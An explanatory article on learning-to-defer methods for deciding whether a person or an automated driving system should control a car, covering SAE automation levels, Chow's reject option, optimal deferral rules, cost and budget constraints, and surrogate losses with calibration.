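# Learning to defer in driving: how an algorithm decides whether the person or the machine should drive

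## What it means to divide driving between a person and a machine

Learning to defer is a set of machine-learning methods for deciding when an automated system should act on a case and when it should leave the case to a person. The system learns from past examples to estimate how likely it and the person each are to be wrong on a given case, then compares the estimates to decide who acts. Computer scientists developed most of these methods on single decisions, such as whether a mole is cancerous. The question of who should act also comes up in a car that can steer, brake and accelerate by itself, because both the car and the person in the driver's seat handle some roads well and others badly.

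On a drive home of an hour and a half in such a car, the first hour might be on a dry motorway with light traffic and clear lane markings. Then rain sets in, and a few miles later the car reaches roadworks, where cones push the traffic across the old lane lines and a worker waves cars through by hand. Most people would give the motorway to the machine and the roadworks to the person, which assumes that the person can drive well through roadworks in the rain after an hour with nothing to do. If the person is half asleep, it might be safer to let the machine creep through slowly, even though it is bad at roadworks too.

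Somebody or something also has to decide who drives. The person can decide by taking the wheel when they see the cones. The manufacturer can decide in advance by listing the conditions in which the machine may drive. Or a function learned from data can decide moment by moment during the drive, which is the approach taken in learning to defer.

### The parts of the problem

The machine driver is the automated system that can steer, brake and accelerate. Deferral means leaving a decision, or control of the car, to the human. The deferral rule is the function that chooses between the human and the machine in each situation. Papers also call it the rejector, the triage policy or the switching policy.

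The rule needs a way to predict what the person would do, since the car can directly compute only the machine driver's next action. The prediction comes from a human model, which is learned from data and estimates how the person would act in a given situation or how likely they are to make a mistake.

A state describes the car and the road at one moment, with details such as speed, position in the lane, distance to the lorry ahead and whether it is raining. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Behind a slow lorry, for instance, a machine driver's policy might be to brake with probability 0.7 and change lane with probability 0.3. People have policies too, though nobody has written them down, and some models of human drivers are attempts to reconstruct these policies from recorded driving.

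Loss is a number that measures how bad a result is. For a label on an image, it is usually 0 if the label is right and 1 if it is wrong, so the average loss is the probability of error, meaning the share of similar cases that the labeller would get wrong. The cases have to be similar because a machine driver might err in one situation in a thousand over a whole year but in one in twenty at wet roadworks, and only the roadworks figure helps to decide who should drive there. Driving also needs a finer scale of loss than right and wrong, since drifting twenty centimetres towards the lane line is a much smaller mistake than hitting a barrier.

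### The levels of driving automation

Engineers and regulators have a standard way of describing who does what in an automated car. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers, defines six levels. They depend on who steers and controls speed, who watches the road and responds to it, and who handles the situation when the system cannot continue. A level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 on one road and Level 0 on the next.

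| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Acting when the system cannot continue | Where the system works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system (the system does one of the two) | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Person who stands ready to take over | Limited conditions |
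| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled person could drive |

At Level 2 the car steers and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver supervises. A Level 2 system cannot recognise some events, so the driver has to notice them and step in without a prompt. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page chart from the US road-safety regulator, sums up the driver's job as "you drive, you monitor", even though the driver's hands and feet may have little to do.

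Level 3 is the first level at which a machine must defer in the full sense. The person may stop watching the road, so the system must detect that it is about to leave the conditions it can handle, or that part of it has failed, and then send a takeover request, the signal that the driver must resume control. SAE International requires the request to leave "sufficient time" for the person to respond but does not specify how many seconds. It also does not expect a Level 3 system to be able to bring the car to safety alone if the person fails to respond, although some can in limited conditions. The person must also react to obvious faults that trigger no request, such as a broken suspension part.

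A Level 4 system needs no driver within the conditions it is designed for. It may invite the passenger to take over when the motorway ends, but if the passenger is asleep it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, stopping or pulling over in a way meant to keep the danger low. Handing over to a person is therefore optional, at least in principle. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where handing over can go wrong. An automated car reaches a construction site that it cannot drive through, and a remote operator guides it over a radio link. If the link degrades halfway, the operator cannot control the car properly, and the car's own system was never meant to drive there, so neither is in a position to drive. The paper proposes allowing remote control only where the car can still carry out a minimal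 risk manoeuvre by itself.

A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds and weather its manufacturer designs it for. This domain can be narrow. According to *Level 3 Automation Is Here*, an undated page by the consultancy Kittelson, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot worked only below 40 miles per hour, on certain divided highways with readable markings, by day, in clear weather and outside construction zones. Those limits may have changed. Even during the dry hour of the drive home above, a system with those limits would have been unusable most of the time unless there was a traffic jam.

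An operational design domain is already a crude deferral rule. It depends on the road and the weather, but not on who the driver is or what state they are in. SAE International deliberately leaves these out of its levels too, defining each level by the role the design assigns to each party, regardless of how well anyone performs it. A driver who ignores the road while using cruise control still has the role of driver. A level therefore specifies who is supposed to be driving, but not who would drive a given stretch of road better, which a learned deferral rule has to estimate.

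### Taking turns, blending and stepping in

Deferral gives each decision to one party. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes it as a mutually exclusive choice, in which either the model predicts or the case goes to a human expert. Human-factors researchers have an older term for this, traded control. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) uses a 1978 definition by Sheridan and Verplank, in which a human and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time and trade control when they work on it at different times. Deferral in a car is traded control in which a learned rule decides when each of them drives.

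In shared control, the person and the machine control the car at the same time. One version applies guiding forces to the steering wheel, which the driver feels and can resist. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) used this to teach people racing skills. The automation steered alongside the learners and reduced its help as they improved. In a study with human participants, these learners drove better and more consistently afterwards than people who had practised alone or with full assistance throughout.

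The theory of deferral does not apply to blended inputs, because it compares the person's error when driving alone with the machine's error when driving alone. A blend can produce an action that neither would have chosen. If the person steers left around an obstacle and the machine steers right, the average of the two inputs sends the car into the obstacle.

Real cars can mix the arrangements. De Winter and colleagues give the example of a driver who shares the steering with the automation while adaptive cruise control handles the speed alone. A handover can also include a stage in which the driver and the machine share control. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi, 2025) describes a system that shifts authority to the driver gradually, at a pace that depends partly on how well the driver is following the intended path. In lane-change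 tests with human drivers, this led to smaller deviations and less driver effort than conventional transitions, which follow a fixed schedule.

It remains an open question whether shared or traded control is better. De Winter and colleagues wrote their article as a debate among themselves and settled on shared control for moderately complex surroundings and traded control for simple ones. Their conclusion is only a considered judgement, since they found only a few experiments comparing the two directly.

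Control can also pass between the driver and the machine without any decision to defer. A Level 2 driver can take over at any moment, sometimes by accident. One driver interviewed for *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), a study of how people understand semi-autonomous cars, said that barely tapping the brake pedal switched the system off. The driver is then in control, though no person or rule has judged the driver to be the safer choice. Automatic emergency braking shifts control the other way, with the machine intervening while the person drives. SAE International leaves it out of its levels of automation because the help lasts only a moment.

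### From a fixed price to a fallible person

The idea that a machine should sometimes decline a case is much older than automated cars. It goes back to two papers by the engineer C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970, both available in IEEE Press's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Chow worked on machines that read printed characters, including the magnetic-ink numerals on business documents. Smudged print made some errors unavoidable, so Chow let the machine reject a character and send it for "rescan or manual inspection".

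Chow put a cost on each result: $W_c$ for a correct reading, $W_r$ for a rejection and $W_e$ for an error, with rejection normally costing more than a correct reading and less than an error. These costs fix a threshold

$$t = \frac{W_r - W_c}{W_e - W_c}$$

and the machine should reject a character whenever the probability of its best guess is below $1 - t$. Suppose a correct reading costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.1. Then $t$ is 0.1, and the machine should read only those characters of which it is at least 90 per cent sure. Chow proved that no other rule achieves the same error rate with fewer rejections. The option has a price even so, because some of the rejected characters are ones that the machine would have read correctly.

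A later survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), separates two reasons for a machine to hold back, ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous when the available information does not settle the answer, as when two sets of lane lines cross at the roadworks and both look valid. More training data may not help in such cases. A case is novel when it is unlike anything in the training data, such as an unfamiliar kind of temporary junction. Both reasons concern the machine's weaknesses and do not take into account the person who will receive the case.

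Chow's formula represents that person by a constant, $W_r$. This is reasonable for a smudged numeral, which a clerk can read in a few seconds and will nearly always get right, but much less so when the person finds the case hard too. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel made this objection in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), which gave learning to defer its name. In one of their examples, a model that detects melanoma does badly on a type without pigment. A model with a reject option would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at that type, the patient is better off with the uncertain model. The same could happen on the road in fog, where a machine driver with radar might be unsure of what is ahead and the person might see even less.

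The change to the mathematics is small. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the machine passes on case $i$ and 0 if it keeps the case, and let $\ell_M(i)$ and $\ell_H(i)$ be the losses of the machine and the human on that case. A machine with a reject option learns to minimise

$$\sum_i \big[(1-s_i)\,\ell_M(i) + s_i\,\gamma\big]$$

where $\gamma$ is the fixed price of a rejection. Learning to defer puts the human's actual loss in its place:

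$$\sum_i \big[(1-s_i)\,\ell_M(i) + s_i\,\ell_H(i)\big]$$

Madras and colleagues proved that rejection is a special case of deferral. If the human's loss is a constant $\alpha$, adding a penalty of $\gamma - \alpha$ for each deferral turns the second sum into the first. Their model also allows the person to have information that the machine lacks. For example, a driver might make eye contact with the worker at the roadworks.

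They found in experiments that deferral could make the combined system both more accurate and less biased. However, they simulated the human decision-makers because records of real decisions were hard to obtain. Three years later, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) gave a procedure for learning the predictor and the deferral rule using only samples of an expert's decisions, and analyzed theoretically why it works.

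### What driving adds

All of this concerns single predictions. In the standard approach, as *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes it, the system learns when to defer from a fixed set of labelled examples and is tested on how well it predicts new ones. The cases are independent, so if the machine misreads one patient's scan, the next patient's scan is unchanged.

Each driving decision affects the situation that follows. If a machine driver enters the roadworks too fast and then defers, the person faces a worse problem than the machine did five seconds earlier. Comparing the two drivers' chances of error at a single moment misses this, so the rule has to account for the later effects of each choice. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (2020) treats the problem as a repeated choice of who controls the car at each step. It proves results about how quickly an algorithm can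 learn to make this choice well, and tests the algorithm on obstacle avoidance in simulated driving.

Handing over also takes time. A doctor can read a deferred scan later, but a driver has to look up, work out what is happening and take hold of the wheel while the car is moving. Something has to steer the car until the driver is ready. Some of the drivers in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* found their cars' handovers predictable, but others described cars that gave back control when the driver was not paying attention and so was least able to take over.

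The person's driving ability also changes, partly because of the deferral rule. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found that common deferral methods can send people a lopsided mix of cases, and in its user study such a mix could make people worse at the most common kind of case. The participants were not driving, but a driver who takes over only at wet roadworks also gets a lopsided mix, and goes for long stretches without practice. An error rate measured before the rule goes into use may therefore be wrong a few months later.

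## The rule that compares human and machine error

At the roadworks on the drive home, the cones leave one lane open, and somebody has to work out which. Call everything the car's sensors record at that moment $x$, and the right answer $y$. The machine driver's answer is $h(x)$ and the person's is $m$. The deferral rule $r(x)$ is 0 when the machine keeps the decision and 1 when it defers. When answers are simply right or wrong, the sum that learning to defer minimises becomes the pair's chance of error. Mozannar and Sontag write this combined loss as

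$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=0] + \mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=1]\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the situations the car meets. A machine that is hopeless at roadworks loses nothing by it, as long as it never has to drive through them.

### Deriving the rule

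For single decisions, the choice of who acts in one situation doesn't affect the loss in another, so the average loss is smallest when the algorithm picks, for each $x$, whoever is less likely to be wrong. Along a drive, however, the choice in one situation can affect the loss in another.

If the machine keeps the decision, its best answer is the one most often right in situations that look the same to its sensors. If the left lane is open in 70 per cent of them, the machine should answer "left", and it will be wrong 30 per cent of the time. In general, its chance of error is $1-\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$, where $k$ runs over the possible answers.

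Now suppose it defers. The chance of error is $1-P(m=y\mid x)$, the share of those same situations in which the person answers wrongly. Deferring is at least as good when this second number is no larger than the first, which gives the optimal rule:

$$r^*(x)=1 \quad\text{when}\quad P(m=y\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$$

A driver who picks the right lane in 80 per cent of such situations should get the decision, and one who does so in 60 per cent should not. In a tie, either choice is equally good, and Mozannar and Sontag give the decision to the human. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) still starts from the same rule.

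This version assumes an ideal machine that knows the true probabilities. Real machines don't, but the argument still holds. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved the rule for any two fixed deciders, however good or bad, by comparing the chance that each one's actual answer is right. Their second decider was a larger model, not a person, but the algebra doesn't depend on that.

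Under the optimal rule, the pair's error rate is the average, across situations, of the smaller of the two parties' error rates, so it can never exceed that of either party alone. Suppose nine in ten decisions come on the motorway, where the machine errs once in 1,000 decisions and the person twice. The rest come at roadworks, where the machine errs 50 times in 1,000 and the person 20. The machine alone makes 5.9 mistakes per 1,000 decisions, the person alone makes 3.8, and the two together make 2.9. The rule gives the person only the roadworks decisions, a tenth of the total, even though the person is the better driver overall.

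*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence of such a gain with real people, though in medicine. It used photographs of the retina that several doctors had each graded for diabetic eye disease. The doctors' error rate was about 5.5 per cent and the algorithm's 4 per cent, and dividing the images between them reduced the overall rate to about 3.5 per cent. The doctors were less likely to err than the algorithm on only about 5 per cent of the images. However, part of the gain came from using the doctors' freed time to get extra opinions on the remaining images, which isn't possible in a car with one driver.

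### Why the machine's confidence is not enough

Chow's rule hands control to the person when the machine's confidence falls below a fixed threshold, such as 0.95, so it doesn't need a model of the human driver. But even when the machine's confidence is perfectly accurate, the rule can hand control to a person who is more likely to make an error than the machine, or keep the machine driving when the person is less likely to make one.

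If the machine is right with probability 0.90 and the person with probability 0.85, the threshold sends the case to the person, which raises the chance of a mistake from 10 to 15 per cent. If the machine is right with probability 0.97 and the person with probability 0.99, the machine keeps the case even though it is three times as likely to err. No single threshold handles both cases correctly, because the first requires one no higher than 0.90 and the second requires one above 0.97.

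The threshold works if the person is equally reliable in every situation. For a driver who is always right 93 per cent of the time, the optimal threshold is 0.93, as with Chow's clerk. Jitkrittum and colleagues give a more general condition, which is that ranking cases by the machine's confidence must put them in the same order as ranking them by the machine's advantage over the second decider. The person's reliability may then vary, provided that the person helps most in the cases where the machine is least confident.

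They tested what happens when this condition fails, using a general image classifier and a second model trained mostly on dogs. When the second model had seen the full range of images, considering its confidence helped little. As they cut its non-dog training images to 4 and then 2 per cent, the threshold rule fell behind because it kept sending the second model difficult pictures of other things. Drivers can also be specialists. Someone who commutes through the same village every day may drive very well there and poorly on an unfamiliar interchange, and the machine's confidence does not reflect that difference.

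Still, a rule based only on the algorithm's confidence can work well. In the retina study, sorting images by the algorithm's own uncertainty beat both full automation and doctors alone. It identified a group, 35 per cent of all the images, on which the algorithm made no mistakes. Sorting by separate predictions of the algorithm's and the doctors' errors raised that share to 44 per cent. Modelling the doctors' errors therefore helped, but most of the benefit on this measure was available without it.

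The full comparison always chooses either the person or the machine, even when neither is likely to drive safely. In dense fog, the machine might have a 40 per cent chance of misjudging the road and the person a 35 per cent chance. The rule would hand over to the person, when the car should slow down or stop. A designer can add this minimal risk manoeuvre as a third option with its own expected loss, and have the rule choose the option with the lowest loss.

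### Putting a price on the human

Calling on the person costs something even when they answer perfectly. It interrupts them, and a handover in a moving car carries risks of its own. Mozannar and Sontag allow for a price $c(x)$, which may differ between situations, on top of the person's errors. The car should then defer only when

$$\text{machine error} - \text{human error} > c(x)$$

If the machine's error is 0.03 and the human's is 0.01, deferring to the human reduces the error by 0.02. That is worthwhile if the penalty for deferring is 0.015, but not if it is 0.025. The penalty has to be in the same units as the loss, so 0.015 treats one interruption as being as bad as a 1.5 per cent chance of a mistake. It should leave out anything the human error already includes. If the 0.01 comes from drivers who had just taken over, it includes the mistakes that the handover caused, and counting them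 again would make the car defer too rarely.

The same condition appears in recent work on paying for forecasts. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) state that consulting an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extends this to buying information for the expert. An expert who would lose the comparison unaided can win it if the advice improves their answer by more than it costs. In a car, the advice might be a camera view of the lane ahead, and the improvement would have to outweigh the few seconds the driver needs to look at it.

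A large enough penalty for consulting an expert can rule out even a much more accurate one. In a forecasting experiment in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026), the penalty for using outside forecasts rose in steps from 0 to 6.4. At 6.4, the system consulted nobody and had an average loss of 4.183, while always consulting would have given an average loss of 8.898, including the penalty. Without the penalty, that second figure is about 2.5, so the outside forecasts were much more accurate, but not by enough to offset the penalty.

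### When one mistake is worse than another

Counting errors treats a missed pedestrian and a needless brake as equally bad. To separate them, let $p$ be the probability, given what the sensors record, that a pedestrian is about to step out. Let $C_{\text{miss}}$ be the cost of failing to brake for one and $C_{\text{brake}}$ the cost of braking for nobody. The machine should choose the cheaper of its two actions, so its expected loss is

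$$\min\big(p\,C_{\text{miss}},\;(1-p)\,C_{\text{brake}}\big)$$

If the person misses a share $a$ of the pedestrians who are there and brakes needlessly on a share $b$ of the clear roads, the expected loss of deferring is

$$p\,a\,C_{\text{miss}} + (1-p)\,b\,C_{\text{brake}}$$

and the car should defer when this is smaller. The table works this out for $p = 0.02$ and two invented drivers. Both brake needlessly on 10 per cent of clear roads, but the attentive one misses 5 per cent of pedestrians and the distracted one misses half.

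| Who decides | Expected loss if both mistakes cost 1 | Expected loss if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.020 (carries on) | 0.980 (brakes) |
| Attentive driver | 0.099 | 0.198 |
| Distracted driver | 0.108 | 1.098 |

When both kinds of error are weighted equally, the machine should keep the case whichever driver is available, because it is right 98 per cent of the time by assuming there is no pedestrian. Once a miss has a weight of 100, the machine's best action is to brake every time, which is nearly always needless, so the attentive driver should take over but the distracted one should not. The two drivers make almost the same number of errors overall, although the distracted one misses ten times as many pedestrians.

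Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, tested unequal error costs on bank fraud. In their central setting, wrongly refusing an honest customer cost 0.057 times as much as letting a fraudster through. They also tested one-fifth of that ratio and five times that ratio. Their method cut the cost of mistakes by 8.4 per cent on average. The nine fraud analysts in these tests were simulated.

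The right ratio for a car is a judgement about harm, which a learning algorithm can only take as given. The public may also forgive a human error more readily than the same error by a machine. Raghu and colleagues represent this by multiplying the machine's loss by a factor $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 5, a machine error of 0.01 counts as 0.05, so the case goes to a driver with an error of 0.03. On the images where their algorithm made no mistakes, even a very large $\lambda$ gives no reason to defer to a doctor. But making no mistakes on a test set does not prove that the chance of one is zero, and over millions of miles a large $\lambda$ would magnify any small chance that remained.

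### A limit on how often the human may be called

Sometimes there is a limit on how many cases the machine can defer, rather than a penalty for each one. A driver may tolerate only so many interruptions, or a remote operator may have thirty cars to look after. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) proves which rule is best when the human can take at most a share $b$ of the cases. The rule ranks the cases by the machine's expected loss minus the human's, then defers from the top until it reaches the limit or the human's expected loss is no longer lower.

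Here are five invented situations, each equally common.

| Situation | Machine error | Human error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet roadworks | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| Unmarked junction | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| Fog | 0.120 | 0.110 | 0.010 |
| Dry motorway by day | 0.001 | 0.002 | −0.001 |
| Motorway late at night | 0.010 | 0.040 | −0.030 |

If the person may take 40 per cent of the cases, they should get the roadworks and the junction, which lowers the average error from 5.2 to 3.6 per cent. If they instead got the two cases where the machine is least sure, the fog and the roadworks, the average would be 4.0 per cent, because the fog would use half the quota for almost no benefit. If the limit rises to 80 per cent, the person should also take the fog but neither motorway case, which leaves part of the quota unused.

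The ranking is optimal because, if the car defers one case and keeps another that has a larger difference, swapping them lowers the total loss without adding any calls. A fixed penalty for each call can select the same cases as a limit on calls. In the example, any penalty between 0.01 and 0.03 selects the same two cases as the 40 per cent limit, and Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, every limit has an equivalent penalty.

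A car meets situations one at a time, so it cannot rank a whole day's situations before deciding. It has to set the cut-off in advance, based on the mix of situations it expects, and it will exceed the limit on a day with unusually many roadworks. The limit in the theorem is an average, so it would not prevent six calls in one hour. Alves and colleagues set their limits per batch of cases, such as a day's work, and assign all the cases in a batch at once. This works better for fraud alerts, which can wait in a queue, than for traffic.

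A more basic obstacle is that nobody knows either party's loss on a new case until somebody has acted and the right answer is known. Okati and colleagues therefore trained another model to approximate the ideal ranking. It led to fewer errors than four other methods in two tests, one on tweets that people had sorted for hate speech and one on galaxy photographs that people had classified by shape. Its best result on the galaxies came with a limit of 60 per cent. A looser limit cannot make an exact rule perform worse, so the model presumably selected some of the wrong cases.

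### What the person knows and the sensors do not

Suppose the person sees exactly what the sensors record and nothing else. Then, for a given $x$, the person's answer carries no further information about the truth, and

$$P(m=y\mid x)=\sum_k P(m=k\mid x)\,P(y=k\mid x)\;\le\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$$

because an average of several probabilities cannot exceed the largest of them. An ideal machine would then have nothing to gain from deferring. A person can be worth asking because the machine has not yet learned everything its sensors could tell it, and more data and better training can shrink that advantage. The other possibility is that the person knows something outside $x$. In that case, as *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues, there is reason to believe that no learning algorithm can make the person unnecessary, however sophisticated it is.

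Suppose a lorry is standing in the lane with its hazard lights on. In half of the situations that produce the same sensor readings, the lorry has broken down, and in the other half it is about to move off. No amount of training can make the machine right more than half the time. A driver who has just heard about the breakdown on the radio might be right nine times in ten.

The deferral rule does not have the radio report either. If half of all drivers have heard it and the others are guessing, the average driver is right 70 per cent of the time, and the rule must use that figure for everyone. It will therefore hand over to some drivers who are only guessing. A better machine, right in 75 per cent of such situations, would keep the decision even when the driver knew the answer. Mozannar and Sontag describe recognising when to defer, without seeing the person's extra information, as the hard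 task.

Someone can also know something useful and still be the worse decision-maker, like a drowsy driver who heard the radio report. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) notes that a person who sees more than the algorithm may forecast less accurately overall and still have something to add. Deferral can use this knowledge only by handing over the driving. Montreuil and colleagues relax this restriction for forecasts by learning to correct an expert's answer before using it, so that a forecaster who always guesses too high becomes worth consulting. The nearest equivalent in a car might be to ask the driver about the lorry and leave the machine to steer.

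### When the estimates are wrong

The rule is optimal only for the true probabilities, but a car has to work with estimates. Jitkrittum and colleagues calculated that each time the rule picks the wrong party, the added loss is the gap between the two true errors, adjusted for any penalty for deferring. Wrong choices therefore add very little loss when the two parties are nearly tied, and the large losses come from estimates that are badly off.

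Suppose the machine's error probability is 0.03 and the human model estimates the driver's at 0.01, but the driver is reading a message and the true figure is 0.10. The car hands over control, and the chance of a mistake more than triples. An overconfident machine makes the opposite mistake. If it estimates its own error probability at 0.01 when the true figure is 0.20, it will keep control when it should hand over to a driver whose error probability is 0.05. For this reason, Raghu and colleagues had to recalibrate their neural network's raw outputs before using them as error probabilities.

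Errors in the estimates do not cancel out over many cases, because the rule uses those estimates to decide who drives. When the human model underestimates the driver's error, the car defers more often, so the driver gets a disproportionate share of the cases where they do worse than predicted. In the retina study, ranking the images by the true difference in error did significantly better than ranking them by the predicted difference. Raghu and colleagues concluded that better predictions of who will err might improve results more than further small gains in the algorithm's diagnostic accuracy.

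In a car, the driver's error is probably harder to estimate than the machine's. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, describes a vehicle that approaches unfamiliar roadworks and asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The glance might mean that the driver has understood the scene, or only that they did as they were asked, and the reply might express only a wish to cooperate. The paper analyses earlier research and reports no new experiment. Feng suggests that tests should measure false predictions of readiness as well as average accuracy, because a model that is right about most drivers can still hand control to one who has not seen the roadworks.

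## Training the machine and the deferral rule from examples

The optimal rule compares the machine's chance of error with the person's, and a car has to learn to estimate both from recorded examples. The natural approach is to search for the machine driver $h$ and deferral rule $r$ that together make the fewest mistakes on those examples. Nobody can carry out that search for a system of realistic size, so researchers minimize a substitute for the error count. The choice of substitute affects how often the car defers and how well it estimates the driver's reliability.

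### Why counting errors does not work

To train a neural network, the training algorithm calculates how the loss would change if each of the network's internal weights moved slightly, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An error count doesn't show which direction that is. If the machine chooses the wrong lane at the roadworks, a tiny change to one weight will almost always leave it choosing the same lane, so the count stays at 1.

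*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) proved that training the machine and the deferral rule together can be hard even in a simple case, where there are two possible answers and each of the two can draw only one straight boundary through the data. Even when some pair of boundaries makes no mistakes, no fast algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The proof assumes that NP and RP, two classes of computing problem, are different, as most computer scientists believe. Without deferral, it is easy to find a single perfect boundary if one exists. Deferral makes the problem hard because the machine needs to be right only on the cases it keeps, and the cases it should keep depend on where it is right.

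Algorithms usually minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the error count. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it also minimises the error count. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) calls this property necessary and fundamental, but it assumes unlimited data and a free choice among all possible functions. A real network can represent only some functions and learns from a finite set of examples. In a simulation where a perfect pair of straight boundaries existed, Mozannar and colleagues found that every earlier method they tried, including those with consistent losses, failed to find a good pair. They designed a new surrogate for such cases. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) proves stronger guarantees that hold for a particular family of models without assuming unlimited data.

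### One extra output for "defer"

Mozannar and Sontag found the first consistent surrogate loss for deferral with more than two possible answers. Each of their training examples is a triple $(x, y, m)$ of what the sensors recorded, the right answer and the person's answer. If a driver failed to brake for a pedestrian, the triple would be the camera image, "brake" and "continue".

The method uses $m$ only to check whether it equals $y$, so a record of whether the driver was right can replace $m$. But the right answer, $y$, has to come from a source other than the driver. If a company trains its machine to copy recorded drivers and counts whatever they did as right, then $m = y$ in every example. The method would learn to defer every time because the driver would appear infallible.

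The network gives a score $g_k$ to each possible answer and one more score, $g_\perp$, to "defer". The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_j e^{g_j}}$$

where $j$ runs over all the answers and "defer". The loss on one example is

$$-\log q_y \;-\; \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log q_\perp$$

The first term is small when the right answer has a large share. The second term is small when "defer" has a large share, and it is included only if the person was right. After training, the car takes the action with the highest score, or hands control to the person if "defer" scores highest.

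Suppose the scores are 1 for "brake", 0 for "continue" and 1 for "defer", and the right answer is to brake. The exponentials are 2.72, 1 and 2.72, so the shares are 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. If the driver was wrong, the loss is $-\log 0.42$, or 0.86. If the driver was right, the second term adds another 0.86, for a total of 1.72.

Training depends only on how the loss changes as the scores change, so it doesn't matter that the loss is higher when the driver was right. The table shows how strongly this example pushes each score up or down.

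| Output | Share | Push if the driver was right | Push if the driver was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.42 | +0.16 | +0.58 |
| Continue | 0.16 | −0.31 | −0.16 |
| Defer | 0.42 | +0.16 | −0.42 |

When the driver was right, training raises the scores for "brake" and "defer" equally, since either would have led to the right action. When the driver was wrong, training lowers the score for "defer" and raises the score for "brake" nearly four times as much as in the first case.

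Over many examples with the same sensor readings, the adjustments from individual examples balance out. Suppose "brake" is right in 60 per cent of them and the driver is right in 80 per cent. The average loss then gives "brake" a weight of 0.6, the alternative action 0.4 and "defer" 0.8. The loss is smallest when the network's output shares are in the same proportions, at about 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44. "Defer" gets the largest share whenever the driver's accuracy is higher than the probability that the best action is right, so the network reproduces the optimal rule. This is the core of Mozannar and Sontag's proof of consistency.

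Mozannar and Sontag tested their method mainly with simulated people. One test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and a simulated person who knew some classes perfectly and guessed at the rest. They mainly compared their method with the one Raghu and colleagues had used on retina photographs, which trains separate models for the machine and for the person's errors. The new method was right about 1 percentage point more often on average. With only 2,000 training images, its lead grew to nearly 8 points (70.1 against 62.3 per cent), which Mozannar and Sontag attributed partly to training one network instead of two. The two methods were almost equally accurate at classifying tweets for hate speech.

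### When the driver is 150 per cent reliable

The system can decide who acts by picking the highest score, but other decisions require the probability that the driver is right. Without it, the system cannot account for a new penalty for deferring, or detect that neither the driver nor the machine is safe in dense fog. The probability must also be calibrated, meaning that in situations where the system gives the driver a 70 per cent chance of being right, the driver should be right about 70 per cent of the time.

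With Mozannar and Sontag's loss, the estimate has to come from $s$, the share of "defer". If the driver's true accuracy is $a$, the ideal share is $s = a/(1+a)$, and rearranging gives

$$a = \frac{s}{1-s}$$

In the example above, a share of 0.44 correctly gives 0.8. However, nothing in the network keeps $s$ below one half. At $s = 0.6$ the formula gives 1.5, which is too high because the probability of being right cannot exceed 1.

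Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, identified this fault and measured how often it occurs. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated person who was right 75 per cent of the time on five classes and guessed on the others. The network's estimate of the person's chance of being right was above 1 for 39.4 per cent of the test images. Even with those estimates capped at 1, estimated and actual accuracy differed by an average of 7.6 percentage points. In a car, a capped estimate would mean assuming the driver cannot make a mistake in the situations where the system most strongly favours handing over.

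Their repair, called one-vs-all, replaces the softmax with separate yes-or-no questions about whether "brake", "continue" and the driver are each right. It converts each score $g$ separately into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-g})$, which always lies between 0 and 1. The loss is the sum of the penalties for each question. With the scores from the braking example, it is 1.32 if the driver was right and 2.32 if the driver was wrong. Verma and Nalisnick proved that this loss is also consistent. It cut the calibration gap on CIFAR-10 to 3.0 points without making the system less accurate. However, the answers' probabilities no longer have to add up to 1. Scores of 1 and 0 give "brake" a 73 per cent chance of being right and "continue" a 50 per cent chance, although only one of them can be right.

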